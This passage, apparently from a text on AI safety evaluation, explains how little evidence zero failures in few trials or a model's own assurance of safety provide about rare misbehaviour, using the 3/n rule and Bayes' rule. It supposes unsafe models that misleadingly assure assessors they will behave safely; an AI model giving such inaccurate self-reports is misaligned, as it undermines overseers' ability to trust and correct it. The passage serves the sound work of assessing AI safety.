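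Safety claims are different because they usually concern rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of $n$ independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its true rate of misbehaviour is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, in conditions that resemble real use. Good calibration on ordinary questions is almost no evidence about a rate that low.

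A model's assurance that it would never do something adds very little. Its value as evidence depends on how much more often a safe model would give it than an unsafe one:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{assurance})}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{assurance})}=\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}\times\frac{P(\text{assurance}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{assurance}\mid\text{unsafe})}$$

Models tend to predict less misbehaviour for themselves than for AI in general, so an unsafe model would probably also say that it will behave safely. Suppose that safe models say this 99 percent of the time and unsafe ones 95 percent. An assessor who is 50 percent confident that a model is safe should become 51 percent confident after hearing it. If each model always repeats its first answer, asking a hundred times should not raise that confidence further, because the later answers add no information.

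An admission would be much stronger evidence than a denial. With the same numbers, 5 percent of unsafe models and 1 percent of safe ones would admit that they might do it, so an admission raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 50 to 83 percent. An admission is therefore a good reason to run the trials on that behaviour first.
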